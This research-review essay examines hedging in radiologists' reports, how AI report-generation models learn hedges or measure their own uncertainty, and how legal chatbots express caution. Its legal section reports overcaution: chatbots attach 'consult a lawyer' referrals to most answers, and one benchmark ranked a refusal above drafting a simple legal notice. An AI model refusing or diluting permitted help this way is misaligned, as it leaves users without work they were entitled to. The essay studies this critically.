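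Hedging out of habit is harder to see, since people seldom notice their own habits. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, admits that almost all radiologists avoid committing themselves at times, "consciously or otherwise". He lists what another radiologist, Langlotz, calls "normal imposters", phrases such as "grossly normal" and "unremarkable" that are used instead of "normal". Another stock phrase, "clinical correlation recommended", advises the doctor to consider the scan alongside the patient's symptoms and other tests. In a survey that Brady describes, 28% of clinicians and 26% of radiologists considered this phrase meaningless, a hedge or an attempt to shift responsibility.

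If hedging is partly habit, teaching should change it even when the cases stay equally difficult. Zafar and colleagues counted certainty phrases in reports at a hospital in Karachi before and after two teaching sessions on their use. The first 40 reports contained 82 phrases, about two per report. A month after the first session, 50 reports contained 47, and a month after the second, another 50 contained 57, about one per report each time. Phrases of intermediate certainty, such as "possibly" and "may represent", fell from 1.3 per report to a little over 0.5.

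Much of the radiologists' earlier hedging was probably habit, since a teaching session is unlikely to have more than halved their actual doubt. But the samples were small and the mix of cases changed between rounds. Zafar and colleagues also didn't check the diagnoses, so some of the radiologists may have learned to leave out doubts they still had. The paper treats firmer language as an improvement in itself, but it is an improvement only if the radiologist has grounds for it.

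A missing reason for the exam, by contrast, can cause real doubt. A University of Chicago team analyzed more than 44,000 reports and found that hedging was more common when the referring doctor hadn't given a meaningful reason for the exam, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The article doesn't say how much more common. The same shadow is more likely to be pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a cough than in someone having a routine check before surgery. A radiologist who doesn't know which patient it is should be less sure, so the hedge is honest, though it comes from missing information on the request form rather than a problem with the film.

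### The case for taking hedges seriously

Some radiologists object to treating hedges as a bad habit. Callen and colleagues argue that differences between specialties may reflect the diseases involved and the difficulty of telling neighbouring organs apart, rather than "malfeasance" by the specialties that hedge most. Brady, despite his complaints, says that many reports are better understood as invitations to a conversation than as final verdicts. On this view, a phrase like "may represent" expresses a deliberate professional judgment, and cutting it would remove information.

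Evidence suggests that radiologists can grade their own certainty well. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis*, an article about a bowel disease, summarises two studies in which radiologists used a fixed certainty scale. In one, their scores for appendicitis on CT correlated strongly with pathologists' findings after surgery. In the other, their scores for whether prostate cancer had spread beyond the gland matched later examination of the tissue.

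But a scale requires the radiologist to stop and choose a level, and everyone using it has the same definitions. Someone dictating the fortieth chest film of the day doesn't stop to choose a level and has no shared definitions to work from. The two studies show that radiologists have useful doubts to report, but not how much of that information ordinary prose conveys.

### Checking X-ray phrases against CT scans

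Wang and colleagues tested ordinary prose directly, using 2,662 pairs of reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Each pair consisted of a chest X-ray report and a report on a CT scan of the same patient taken within 12 hours. They treated the X-ray report as the prediction and the CT report as the answer, since CT shows the chest in much more detail. They used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to extract each condition and the certainty phrase attached to it. On 150 hand-labelled samples, the model was right 97% of the time for X-ray reports and 91% for CT reports.

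The usual way to score such predictions is to give each phrase a single number, such as 70% for "likely". Wang and colleagues instead gave each phrase a probability distribution, a curve showing the range of chances it might stand for. They fitted the curves to survey answers from 142 radiologists. According to MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, the curve for "consistent with" peaks sharply between 90% and 100%, while the curve for "may represent" has a broad hump centered on 50%.

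To measure calibration, they divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 narrow bands and estimated how often the condition was present in each:

rate in a band = Σ (w × y) ÷ Σ w

Here y is 1 if the CT report confirms the condition and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the share of the phrase's curve that lies inside the band. Each report therefore counts partly towards many bands. For example, a wider band from 60% to 70% might hold 10% of the curve for "may represent" and 30% of the curve for "likely". If each phrase appears in 100 reports, and CT confirms 60 of the "may represent" reports and 70 of the "likely" reports, the rate is (0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 70) ÷ (0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 100), or 67.5%. That is close to the middle of the band, so calibration there is good. The expected calibration error is then calculated from the gaps in all the bands as usual.

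When radiologists expressed low certainty, as with "possibly", the condition turned up more often than the wording implies, and when they expressed high certainty, as with "likely", it turned up less often. They were generally underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. Individual radiologists also favored different words. The one the paper calls Bo often wrote "may", while Christen often wrote "likely".

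Defensive hedging would explain half of this pattern. If radiologists write "possibly" to be safe when they think pneumonia is probable, "possibly" will come true too often. But fear of lawsuits doesn't explain why "likely" is too strong. Inconsistent wording could explain both halves. When radiologists use the same phrase for different levels of certainty, each phrase covers a mixture of cases, which pulls how often it comes true towards the overall average. If they chose phrases at random, every phrase would come true equally often, so the weak ones would look underconfident and the strong ones overconfident. With an agreement score of 0.217, we should expect some of this effect.

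Wang and colleagues then worked out which phrases radiologists should use instead. For every pair of phrases, they calculated the cost of replacing one with the other:

cost = (calibration error after the swap − calibration error now) ÷ share of statements using the old phrase

A negative cost means the swap helps. The researchers fed these costs into a method called optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to turn one mixture into another, and added a penalty for straying too far from the radiologists' current mix of phrases. The resulting map might, for example, change 30% of a radiologist's uses of "likely" to "maybe". Without the penalty, the map might turn every "present" into "maybe", which could improve calibration while making the reports nearly useless.

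For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the map recommends "may" in place of "present" and "likely". The paper contradicts itself about atelectasis. Its text recommends replacing "absent" with "may", but a figure caption has "may" replacing "present". The text is almost certainly right, because the aim was to correct underconfidence, and replacing "present" with "may" would worsen it by lowering the stated chance of disease. The new wording reduced the calibration error on the reports that Wang and colleagues had held back for testing.

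The advice in both examples is to hedge more. This seems to conflict with the teaching sessions in Karachi, which aimed to make reports firmer. The two could be compatible if radiologists hedge too much about some conditions and too little about others, but counting phrases would not show this.

These results have three possible weaknesses. Patients who have a CT scan within hours of an X-ray are probably sicker or harder to diagnose than most, so disease may be more common among them than the radiologist had reason to expect. The CT reports also contain hedges, which the researchers had to convert into probable answers using the same kind of curves. Finally, the curves seem to come from a survey in which radiologists chose their preferred phrase for each level of certainty. If so, the curves describe what radiologists mean, which isn't always what the referring doctor understands.

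The comparison also leaves out the radiologist's private opinion. If "possibly pneumonia" is correct 60% of the time, the radiologist may have been too doubtful, which is an error of judgment, or may have been 60% sure and chosen a weak phrase, which is a hedge in McCoubrie's sense. To tell these apart, someone would have to ask radiologists for a private probability as they dictate each report, then compare it with both the phrase and the CT scan.

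Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the leading language models of 2024, which answered general questions and picked a certainty phrase from a list of twelve. On a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.22, and a phrase map reduced it to 0.10. The models had lower errors when the phrases and their meanings came from GPT-4o than when they came from a survey of people. On science questions, for example, GPT-4o's error was 0.11 with its own definitions and 0.20 with the human ones, which are the only definitions an ordinary reader would have had.

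## Whose doubt does an AI-written radiology report express?

When a report-generation model writes that a shadow "may represent" pneumonia, the doubt could be the model's own, or it could be copied from radiologists' reports on similar films. Some researchers train models to hedge where a radiologist would. Others measure the model's uncertainty, usually without looking at the hedges in its report.

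In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) train a model to attach confidence scores to its reports. They write that work on learning uncertain phrasing from reports "aims to reproduce the confidence expressions of radiologists" and doesn't target the model's own uncertainty.

### Turning radiologists' hedges into probabilities

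To copy radiologists' doubt, a model needs data on how much doubt each sentence expresses. Older labelling programs sort findings into positive, negative and uncertain, which puts "most likely pneumonia" and "pneumonia is less likely" in the same group. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) replaced the "uncertain" label with a probability. They did this for the 2,066 cases where the radiologist had hedged in Lunguage, a set of 1,473 chest X-ray reports with 14,049 labelled findings. The expanded dataset is called Lunguage++.

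First, they had a language model pick out the words that cast doubt on each finding, and kept the 42 phrases that appeared at least ten times. The most common was "or" (373 times), as in "atelectasis or pneumonia", followed by "likely" (239), "may" (215), "suggesting" (74) and "cannot be excluded" (71).

The researchers then ranked the phrases by how certain they sounded. Doctors give inconsistent answers when asked to put a number on a phrase, so the researchers used an easier question, asking four language models which of two sentences sounded more certain that the finding was present. Each model compared every pair of phrases ten times, using different example sentences with the name of the finding blanked out, for a total of 8,610 comparisons per model. TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks video-game players from their match results, then converted the wins and losses into a score for each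 phrase. "Less likely" scored lowest at 7.07, and "most likely" scored highest at 43.44.

Six doctors judged 50 of the same pairs. On average they agreed with the ranking 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One general practitioner agreed on 66% of pairs and an internist on 86%.

The context of a phrase can change its strength, so Rabaey and colleagues then compared each of the 2,066 hedged sentences with phrases from the ranking until its own position settled. Finally, two radiologists gave probabilities to example sentences containing the top and bottom phrases, and the averages (0.839 and 0.170) fixed the two ends of a curve:

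p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.089 × (μ − 24.89)))

Here μ is the sentence's score. Every sentence starts at 25, which corresponds to a probability of almost exactly 0.5. A score of 35 corresponds to 0.71.

Radiologists hedged in 48.7% of the 439 mentions of pneumonia, and the hedged sentences had an average probability of 0.42, ranging from 0.10 to 0.87. In the 225 firm mentions, they ruled pneumonia out 193 times and stated that the patient had it only 32 times, about 7% of all mentions. They hedged only 1.2% of the time about pneumothorax, where air escapes into the space around the lung. A model that learns from these reports will learn to hedge about pneumonia and be firm about pneumothorax, however well it can detect either condition.

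The 0.42 measures how likely the sentences make pneumonia sound, as judged by four language models and two radiologists. It is a target for a model that should sound like a radiologist. Nobody checked whether the patients had pneumonia, and the figure doesn't incorporate any report-generation model's confidence.

Rabaey and colleagues also accounted for findings that radiologists leave unstated. A radiologist who writes "congestive heart failure" may not mention the enlarged heart that usually comes with it. Using rules that experts wrote for 14 diagnoses, the researchers added 4,761 of these findings and gave each the same probability as its diagnosis. They admit that this is crude, because a radiologist can be surer of the enlarged heart than of the heart failure. The same omissions complicate sampling consistency, because a repeated report that doesn't mention the heart's size may still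 imply it.

### Training a model to hedge like a radiologist

*CURV* (2025) presents a system for writing chest X-ray reports and criticizes existing models for leaving out words like "likely" and "possible". Its model is fairly small, with 3 billion parameters, and was trained in three stages. The first used 112,111 examples that tie a hedged phrase to a part of the X-ray. In one, the model had to draw a box around the lower left lung and write that the spots there "most likely represent nipple shadows". The second stage used 2,000 reports to which a language model had added a written chain of reasoning. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own reports and received rewards for correct format, coherence and accuracy. The accuracy reward also took account of how the report expressed uncertainty.

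*CURV* aims for a model that expresses "appropriate levels of diagnostic confidence". At least in the first stage, the appropriate level is the one expressed in the radiologist's report. A language model acting as judge scored the system's uncertainty wording higher as training went on, but the scores don't show whether the system was any less sure of the findings it hedged.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *UR2-MLLM*. They proposed that a model, like a radiologist, should look again at any part of a film it is unsure about. They describe their model as deciding when to do this "based on its own uncertainty".

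In the first stage of training, which used about 101,000 films, the model was told to find "anatomical regions where the radiologist expressed diagnostic uncertainty". The researchers identified those regions by searching the reports for a list of hedges. The list includes "consistent with", the phrase that radiologists in the survey described earlier most often chose when they were 100% confident. So the radiologists probably had no doubt about some of the regions the model learned to find.

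In the second stage, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite written reasoning from the CURV project. Wherever a reasoning sentence matched a region that the first stage had flagged as uncertain, the new version had to contain one of twelve hedges, such as "may", "appears" or "suggestive of". If it didn't, the language model had to try again, and if that failed too, a simple rule inserted "may" or "which may". Each hedged sentence was followed by a command to look at the region again and a short summary of the second look. The summary also had to contain a hedge, even when it was meant to confirm the finding.

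In one example that the paper presents as a success, the radiologist reported mild cardiomegaly, the medical term for an enlarged heart, without hedging. The model's reasoning includes the phrase "mild cardiomegaly, which may indicate an enlarged heart". After a second look at the heart, the model describes it as enlarged, "consistent with mild cardiomegaly". Uncertainty about the film can't justify the "may", because the two terms mean the same thing. The reasoning also describes a mass beside the left lung that "appears to be consistent with a tumor", although the radiologist reported no mass.

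The third stage rewarded the model for format, coherent reasoning, agreement with the radiologist's findings, and focusing on a region that fitted its summary better than random regions of the same size did. None of these rewards depended on whether hedged claims were wrong more often than firm ones.

Chen and colleagues tested when the model looked again on 3,858 studies, 35.0% of which they counted as needing a second look. After the second stage, the model looked again in 25.5% of the studies and caught 25.6% of those that needed it. A model that chose at random would have done just as well, since looking again at a random quarter of the studies catches a quarter of the ones that matter. After reinforcement learning, the model looked again in 51.6% of the studies and caught 64.3% of those that needed it. That is better than chance, but not by much. The figures imply that it also looked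 again in about 45% of the studies that didn't need it. (A caption in the appendix puts the final rate of second looks at 74.5%. If that were right and the 64.3% still held, the model would have done worse than chance.)

According to the limitations section, the likely cause is that hedges in reports are a "coarse and weakly constrained signal" of uncertainty. It suggests that radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities might work better.

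The most useful evidence on style is in the appendix, where Chen and colleagues count hedges per thousand words in radiologists' reports on 200 test cases and in three models' output for the same cases.

| Phrase | Radiologists | After the second stage | After reinforcement learning | Same, without the reward for second looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "appears" | 2.03 | 4.34 | 8.11 | 6.65 |
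| "suggestive of" | 0.49 | 2.17 | 4.74 | 2.77 |

Radiologists used "likely" more than any other hedge, but all three models used "appears" most. A model that only learned to predict the next word of real reports should hedge about as often as radiologists do. This model learned from sentences that someone had deliberately filled with hedges, and reinforcement learning then made it hedge more. Some of the difference may arise because the models' output includes reasoning, and people may hedge more when they think aloud than when they write up a result. But that can't explain why the use of "appears" almost doubled between the second and third stages, when the films, instructions and format stayed the same.

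The reinforcement learning may have improved the placement of hedges, even though it also added more of them. GPT-4o scored 50 outputs per model on whether hedges appeared only where the evidence was uncertain, and the average rose from 2.38 to 2.56 out of 5. A score of 3 means that some hedges are warranted and others misplaced. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-4o compared the output with the radiologist's report, not with the image itself. The paper says the improvement matches a calibration analysis of individual findings but doesn't include that analysis, which might have shown whether hedged findings were wrong more often.

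### Measuring the model's own doubt

The other approach starts with the model's behaviour. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of sampling consistency to chest X-ray reports generated by the model RaDialog.

For the report as a whole, they compared the first report on a film with each of the repeated ones using GREEN, a metric in which a language model matches the findings in two reports and counts the serious errors. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the average agreement. For single sentences, they used RadGraph, a program that extracts body parts and observations from a report and labels each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent:

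sentence uncertainty = average over the repeated reports of (1 − share of the sentence's labelled items that also appear in the repeated report)

Setting aside the 20% of reports with the highest uncertainty scores raised the factual accuracy of the rest by 10%. Within a report, the sentence with the highest uncertainty was also the least accurate 82.9% of the time. So RaDialog's behaviour indicates where it is likely to be wrong, and a radiologist could use this to decide what to check. Xu (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Large Vision Language Models for Automated Radiology Report Generation*, compared 16 such scores with six measures of report quality.

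The sentence score can wrongly count a difference in hedging as disagreement about whether a finding is present, because RadGraph's labels treat a hedge as part of the finding. Suppose the first report reads "possible pneumonia" and RadGraph extracts one item from it, pneumonia, labeled "uncertain". If five of ten repeated reports read the same and the other five read "pneumonia" without a hedge, the uncertainty is 0.5, although none of the reports rules out pneumonia.

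Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues (2026), in *CONRep*, avoided this problem in one of their two experiments by not using reports at all. They asked the model MedGemma a yes-or-no question about each of ten findings and read off the probabilities it gave to the two words:

p = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns such scores into a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. "Yes" gets a strangeness score of 1 − p, and "no" gets p. The researchers scored the true answers on 30% of the films and set a limit that would admit about 95% of them. On the remaining films, they kept every answer that scored within the limit. With a limit of 0.7, for example, a film with p = 0.9 would keep only "yes" and count as certain, while a film with p = 0.5 would keep both answers and count as uncertain.

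For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, 46% of cases were certain. MedGemma's scores separated films with consolidation from films without it much better in the certain cases (AUC 0.90) than in the uncertain ones (0.74). The AUC is the chance that a random film with the finding scores higher than a random film without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For calcification, the AUC was 0.64 in the certain cases and 0.62 in the uncertain ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MedGemma was bad at spotting calcification overall, and its probabilities were little help in predicting when it would fail. A hedge that accurately reflected those probabilities would therefore give a doctor much more useful information about consolidation than about calcification, where it would give almost none.

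In the second experiment, MedGemma wrote the impression sections of reports, and a separate model scored how well each one matched its image. Impressions classed as certain were slightly more similar to the radiologist's text than uncertain ones were (0.738 against 0.722), and the most uncertain group was less similar, at 0.654. But the score is an external check on the report and doesn't measure MedGemma's own uncertainty. Elyassirad and colleagues also didn't examine whether the impressions contained hedges.

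### When scoring rewards a radiologist's style

Most of these results depend on comparing a generated report with a radiologist's report on the same film. If the comparison is sensitive to hedging, a model can score lower for stating a correct finding plainly when the radiologist hedged it.

The pneumonia figures in Lunguage show how this could happen. Radiologists hedged in 48.7% of their mentions of pneumonia. If a metric treats "uncertain" as a separate label, a model that always identified pneumonia correctly and never hedged would agree with the radiologists on at most 51.3% of those mentions. A less accurate model that had learned when radiologists hedge could score higher. Using the same metric as a training reward would push the more accurate model to hedge about findings it can identify reliably.

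*Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the style of a radiologist's report affects the scores of models graded against it. Its method, ReREF, uses a language model to rewrite radiologists' reports in twelve ways meant to preserve the medical content, such as shortening the list of normal findings, changing the terminology or swapping one hedge for another. Radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found a difference that could change a patient's treatment in only 1.2% of them. The researchers then scored nine report-generation models on four datasets against both the original and the rewritten reports.

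Many scores changed a lot. In one case, a model's report got 0.833 from GREEN when compared with the original and 0 when compared with a version that summarised the normal findings more briefly. The generated report was the same both times, and its one real mistake in both comparisons was a missed granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule).

Model rankings changed too. When the researchers used the original MIMIC-CXR reports, the model Libra was clearly ahead of another model, CheXOne, on the RadCliQ-v1 metric. After the rewriting, Libra was clearly ahead in only two of the twelve versions, the models tied in four, and CheXOne was clearly ahead in six.

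Jeong and colleagues also measured how widely each metric's scores shifted, relative to its normal variation between models and datasets. Averaged across the twelve kinds of rewriting, this relative spread was 0.08 for CRIMSON, a newer metric that ignores normal findings, 0.25 for GREEN and 0.74 for the RadGraph score. CURV and UR2-MLLM report gains on the RadGraph score as evidence of better medicine. Chen and colleagues, for example, report 21.5 for their model against 19.5 for CURV. Some of that gain may be real, but the metric can't separate it from a closer match to how radiologists at one hospital write.

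The study supports only a limited conclusion about hedges. Its discussion of the results gives no separate figure for the hedging rewrites, and its most dramatic examples involve changes in the level of detail. The hedging rewrites were also mild, because they had to keep the radiologist's level of confidence the same. This ruled out changing a hedge to a firm statement, which is the change that would matter most. "Worrisome for" became "concerning for", which is unlikely to affect the score from a metric that labels both as uncertain.

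At least one of the permitted swaps may have changed the meaning anyway. Jeong and colleagues treat "consistent with" and "likely represents" as equally confident, but the survey of radiologists suggests that "consistent with" expresses much more confidence. A lower score from the metric after that swap might therefore have been justified.

This also complicates research on models' own uncertainty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used radiologists' reports to decide which sentences were inaccurate, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues used GREEN scores to train their model's confidence. A confidence score that predicts agreement with a radiologist's report may partly predict agreement with the radiologist's style. This is less of a problem for Elyassirad and colleagues' yes-or-no experiment, because three radiologists had labelled each film directly for the presence or absence of every finding.

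### The comparison nobody has published

No published study seems to have compared the hedges in AI-written radiology reports with the same model's confidence, or checked whether its hedged findings are wrong more often than its firm ones. Several studies came close. Wang, Zhou and colleagues had the repeated reports needed but didn't separate the hedges from the findings. Elyassirad and colleagues had MedGemma's probabilities and its written impressions, but for different sets of films. Lunguage++ provides a scale for how certain a sentence sounds, which researchers could apply to a model's sentences as easily as to a radiologist's.

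The evidence suggests that training can change how often a model hedges without a matching change in its doubt. The frequency of "appears" in UR2-MLLM's output almost doubled during reinforcement learning. Much of the increase is probably stylistic, because the model is unlikely to have become twice as unsure of the same films while its agreement with the radiologists' findings rose slightly.

The remaining hedges still have some use, since UR2-MLLM's second looks, which its training tied to hedges, fell on the right films somewhat more often than chance. But a doctor reading "appears" in such a report can't tell whether the film was hard to read or the model just writes that way. The repeated reports from RaDialog and the probabilities from MedGemma better indicate where those models go wrong, but the wording of their reports conveys none of this information to the doctor.

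## Do models copy the caution of lawyers?

Models probably do copy lawyers' caution, but there is much less evidence for this than in radiology. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often AI models get the law wrong, and a few compare the models' stated confidence with their accuracy. None seems to have counted words like "likely" or "arguably" in AI-written legal memos and checked them against the model's confidence. The argument for copying is based mainly on how training works, since a model that learns to predict lawyers' prose will also learn where lawyers hedge.

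### What a lawyer's hedge is for

A client deciding whether to sue or settle needs a forecast of what a court will do, and the law is often unclear. Fore (2019), in *A Court Would Likely (60–75%) Find*, looked at the guides that teach American law students to write these forecasts. Thirteen used or recommended "probably", and seven did the same for "likely". One guide tells students to err on the side of hedging, joking that this covers them, but rejects percentages: "We're lawyers, not bookies." Fore would keep the words but define each one with a range, as in the article's title.

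According to Fore, lawyers aren't liable for a well-reasoned prediction that turns out wrong, but they must explain the client's prospects well enough for the client to make a decision.

Professional rules can also keep a lawyer's real opinion out of the text. Auditors ask a company's lawyers how likely the company is to lose its pending lawsuits, but the lawyers have a duty of confidentiality. Under a 1976 American Bar Association policy, they should predict the outcome only in the few clear cases where a loss is "probable" or "remote". The policy uses "probable" to mean that the client's chances of winning are slight, while the accounting standard defines it as "likely to occur". A lawyer who thinks the client has a 70% chance of losing may therefore give the auditor no prediction.

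### Tax opinions put rough numbers on words

US tax lawyers come closest to using a fixed scale. Their formal opinions grade how likely a court would be to uphold a client's tax treatment, and several of the grades have a legal definition. Ventry and Borden (2014), in *Probability, Professionalism, and Protecting Taxpayers*, give percentages for the grades in the official rules. Smith, in *Tax opinion confidence levels*, notes that the "should" grade has no direct basis in the tax code or regulations, and "will" is likewise a matter of custom. For both, the table uses the law firm Wood LLP's estimates from *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion*.

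| Grade | Source of the term | Rough chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Will" | Custom | 90% or more (Wood LLP) |
| "Should" | Custom | About 60% or more (Wood LLP) |
| "More likely than not" | Regulations, with a number | More than 50% |
| "Substantial authority" | Regulations, in words | 40–50% (Ventry and Borden) |
| "Reasonable basis" | Regulations, in words | 10–20% (Ventry and Borden) or about one in three (Wood LLP) |

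Even official definitions can mislead an outsider. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) calls "reasonable basis" a "relatively high standard", which few people would take to mean a 10–20% chance.

The grades matter because they determine who pays a penalty if the position fails. The Tax Adviser explains that someone preparing a return generally needs substantial authority for a position. A reasonable basis is enough if the return discloses the position, while tax shelters require "more likely than not". An adviser can therefore use a "reasonable basis" opinion to support a position that will probably lose. The percentage covers only the legal merits, because the adviser can't count the chance that nobody audits the return.

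Clients want these tax opinions partly as a defence against penalties and as "a version of insurance", according to the UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022). An adviser who is 80% sure might therefore write only "more likely than not" if that is all the client needs, so even the best-defined legal hedge may give only a lower limit on the lawyer's confidence.

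The same word can also express different levels of confidence in different documents. In tax opinions, "should" is a step below "will", but in the opinion letters that lawyers write for business deals, recent authorities treat "should" as equal to "would", the strongest grade. A model could learn which meaning each kind of document uses and still write "should" in a tax opinion without weighing the legal authorities that are supposed to justify it.

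### "Consult a lawyer" isn't a lawyer's hedge

Chatbots often add vaguer cautions to legal answers, such as "it depends on the jurisdiction" or "consult a lawyer". These can be good advice, but they are compatible with any level of confidence in the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) treats a specific filing deadline as a consequential claim, but usually does not extend this to a reminder that deadlines vary and that the reader should check local rules. The reminder is true even if the deadline in the previous sentence is wrong. "It depends" answers the question only if the writer explains what the answer depends on.

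Models probably didn't get "consult a lawyer" from legal memos, since lawyers have little reason to write it to each other. Company policy and safety training are likelier sources. In 2023 Anthropic's published principles for its chatbot Claude told it to avoid giving specific legal advice and "instead suggest asking a lawyer". *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, likewise bars personalised legal advice but allows information on how to find an attorney. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged a labelling mistake in a test of reward models. A user wanted help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a fence, and the test rated a refusal that recommended a lawyer above an answer that offered to draft the notice and included a disclaimer. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

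Disclaimers can also have a legal purpose. In 1999 a federal court found that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for making wills and similar documents, counted as practising law. Texas then changed its statute to exempt software that carries a disclaimer, regardless of the quality of the documents it produces.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots refer people to a lawyer or legal aid group. The researchers turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal practice into conversations in which a user describes a problem and makes three requests for help. They ran the conversations on 23 chatbots and used a language model to label the 26,910 answers. Of these answers, 81.0% contained a referral, but the rate ranged from 38.8% for OpenAI's chat-latest to 96.0% for Google's Gemma 2-2B. When a model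 includes a referral in 96% of its answers, readers can learn very little from the referral about how good a particular answer is.

Referrals became less common after the first answer in 22 of the 23 chatbots, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points. The models may just have been avoiding repetition. Greater confidence probably doesn't explain the drop, because the later requests were no safer to answer.

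Escher and colleagues also report that newer chatbots refer people to lawyers less often, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Their evidence that newer chatbots give more specific legal advice is stronger (p = 0.0038). Claude Fable 5, released after Anthropic dropped its restriction, gave such advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap. A lawyer who reviewed some of Fable 5's step-by-step instructions found them "[w]orrying in [their] certainty".

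In a medical study, models recommended a professional more often to some readers than to others, even when the case was the same. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models answered questions about the same mental health cases, written from the viewpoint of a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. The models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to clinicians. This difference makes sense, because a clinician already is a professional. Researchers could easily run the same test with lawyers and their clients.

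### How confident models are when they get the law wrong

Dahl and colleagues found in 2024 that general-purpose models invented law at least 58% of the time, and in a 2025 evaluation, commercial research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. Those studies tested older models, but newer ones still make legal mistakes with confidence.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models notice when the right authority is missing. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, but left out the description of that case's holding (what the court decided). The model had to choose the missing holding from five options or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of these questions.

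In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir also asked one model, GPT-6 Luna, for its confidence. When none of the holdings was correct but the model chose one anyway, its average confidence was 91%. Its expected calibration error was 0.29. The confidence scores were still somewhat useful, because rejecting answers below 90% confidence reduced these errors about as well as having a second model check the answers. But Demir mostly used cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

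John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a score of 9 or 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

The prompt told each chatbot to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. John and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the scores. They also don't report how many correct answers scored 9 or 10, so readers can't tell from the table whether answers with high scores were more likely to be correct.

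In one of its errors, Meta AI left out a needed hedge, treating a legal question as settled and giving a confidence score of 10. The question was whether a 2018 amendment applies to older contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled on this in 2022 but recalled the ruling in 2024, so a careful lawyer would say the point is unsettled.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly also shows this problem. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time which side should win in 500 hard disputes based on real cases. They asked each question 20 times with randomness set to zero. Depending on the model, the answers were inconsistent on 10.6% to 50.4% of the questions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar case in which a model said without qualification that installing a trampoline can count as landscaping, but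 gave the opposite answer to other prompts.

None of this shows that the models were imitating lawyers, since they gave confidence scores only when asked. But there is some evidence that models can learn legal style without learning the law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions on a written Polish legal exam, though the examiners praised the models' style and language. This evidence comes from a single exam and from models that are now old.

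### A memo with the hedge in the wrong place

Suppose a buyer and a seller agree by text message on the sale of a house, and the seller backs out. A model writes a memo for the buyer's lawyer that includes these two sentences:

- "A court would likely find that a contract for the sale of land must generally be in writing, although this may vary by jurisdiction."
- "In *Harlow v. Denby* (2016), the state supreme court held that a text message signed with a first name satisfies this requirement."

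The memo hedges on the need for a written contract, although this is a settled general rule in the US, with some exceptions. But it presents *Harlow v. Denby*, an invented case, as real.

A model that copies the hedging habits of legal writing would hedge its forecasts and state its citations flatly. Lawyers hedge their forecasts, so "a court would likely find" is a stock phrase. They usually state citations flatly because they have looked up the case. The standard citation format of names, court and year also has no place for "probably", and a model can copy that format without looking anything up.

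Now suppose the lawyer asks the model about each point 20 more times. All 20 answers agree that the contract must be in writing, so the model's intrinsic confidence in the rule is 1.0. But when the lawyer asks what *Harlow v. Denby* decided, 16 answers contradict the memo, so its confidence in the citation is only 0.2. If readers take the hedged sentence to mean a 70% chance and the flat one a 95% chance, the faithfulness scores are:

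rule: 1 − |0.70 − 1.0| = 0.70

citation: 1 − |0.95 − 0.2| = 0.25

(The lawyer has to ask about the case by name. If the question were just "Which case covers text messages?", the model might name a different case each time without contradicting the memo.)

In a longer memo, the hedges could lead the lawyer to check the wrong sentences. Suppose the memo has eight forecasts and 12 citations, each in its own sentence, and the model hedges six of the forecasts and none of the citations. If one forecast and three citations are wrong, a lawyer who checks only the hedged sentences will find at most one of the four errors. Adding "consult a licensed attorney" at the end wouldn't help, because it applies equally to all 20 sentences.

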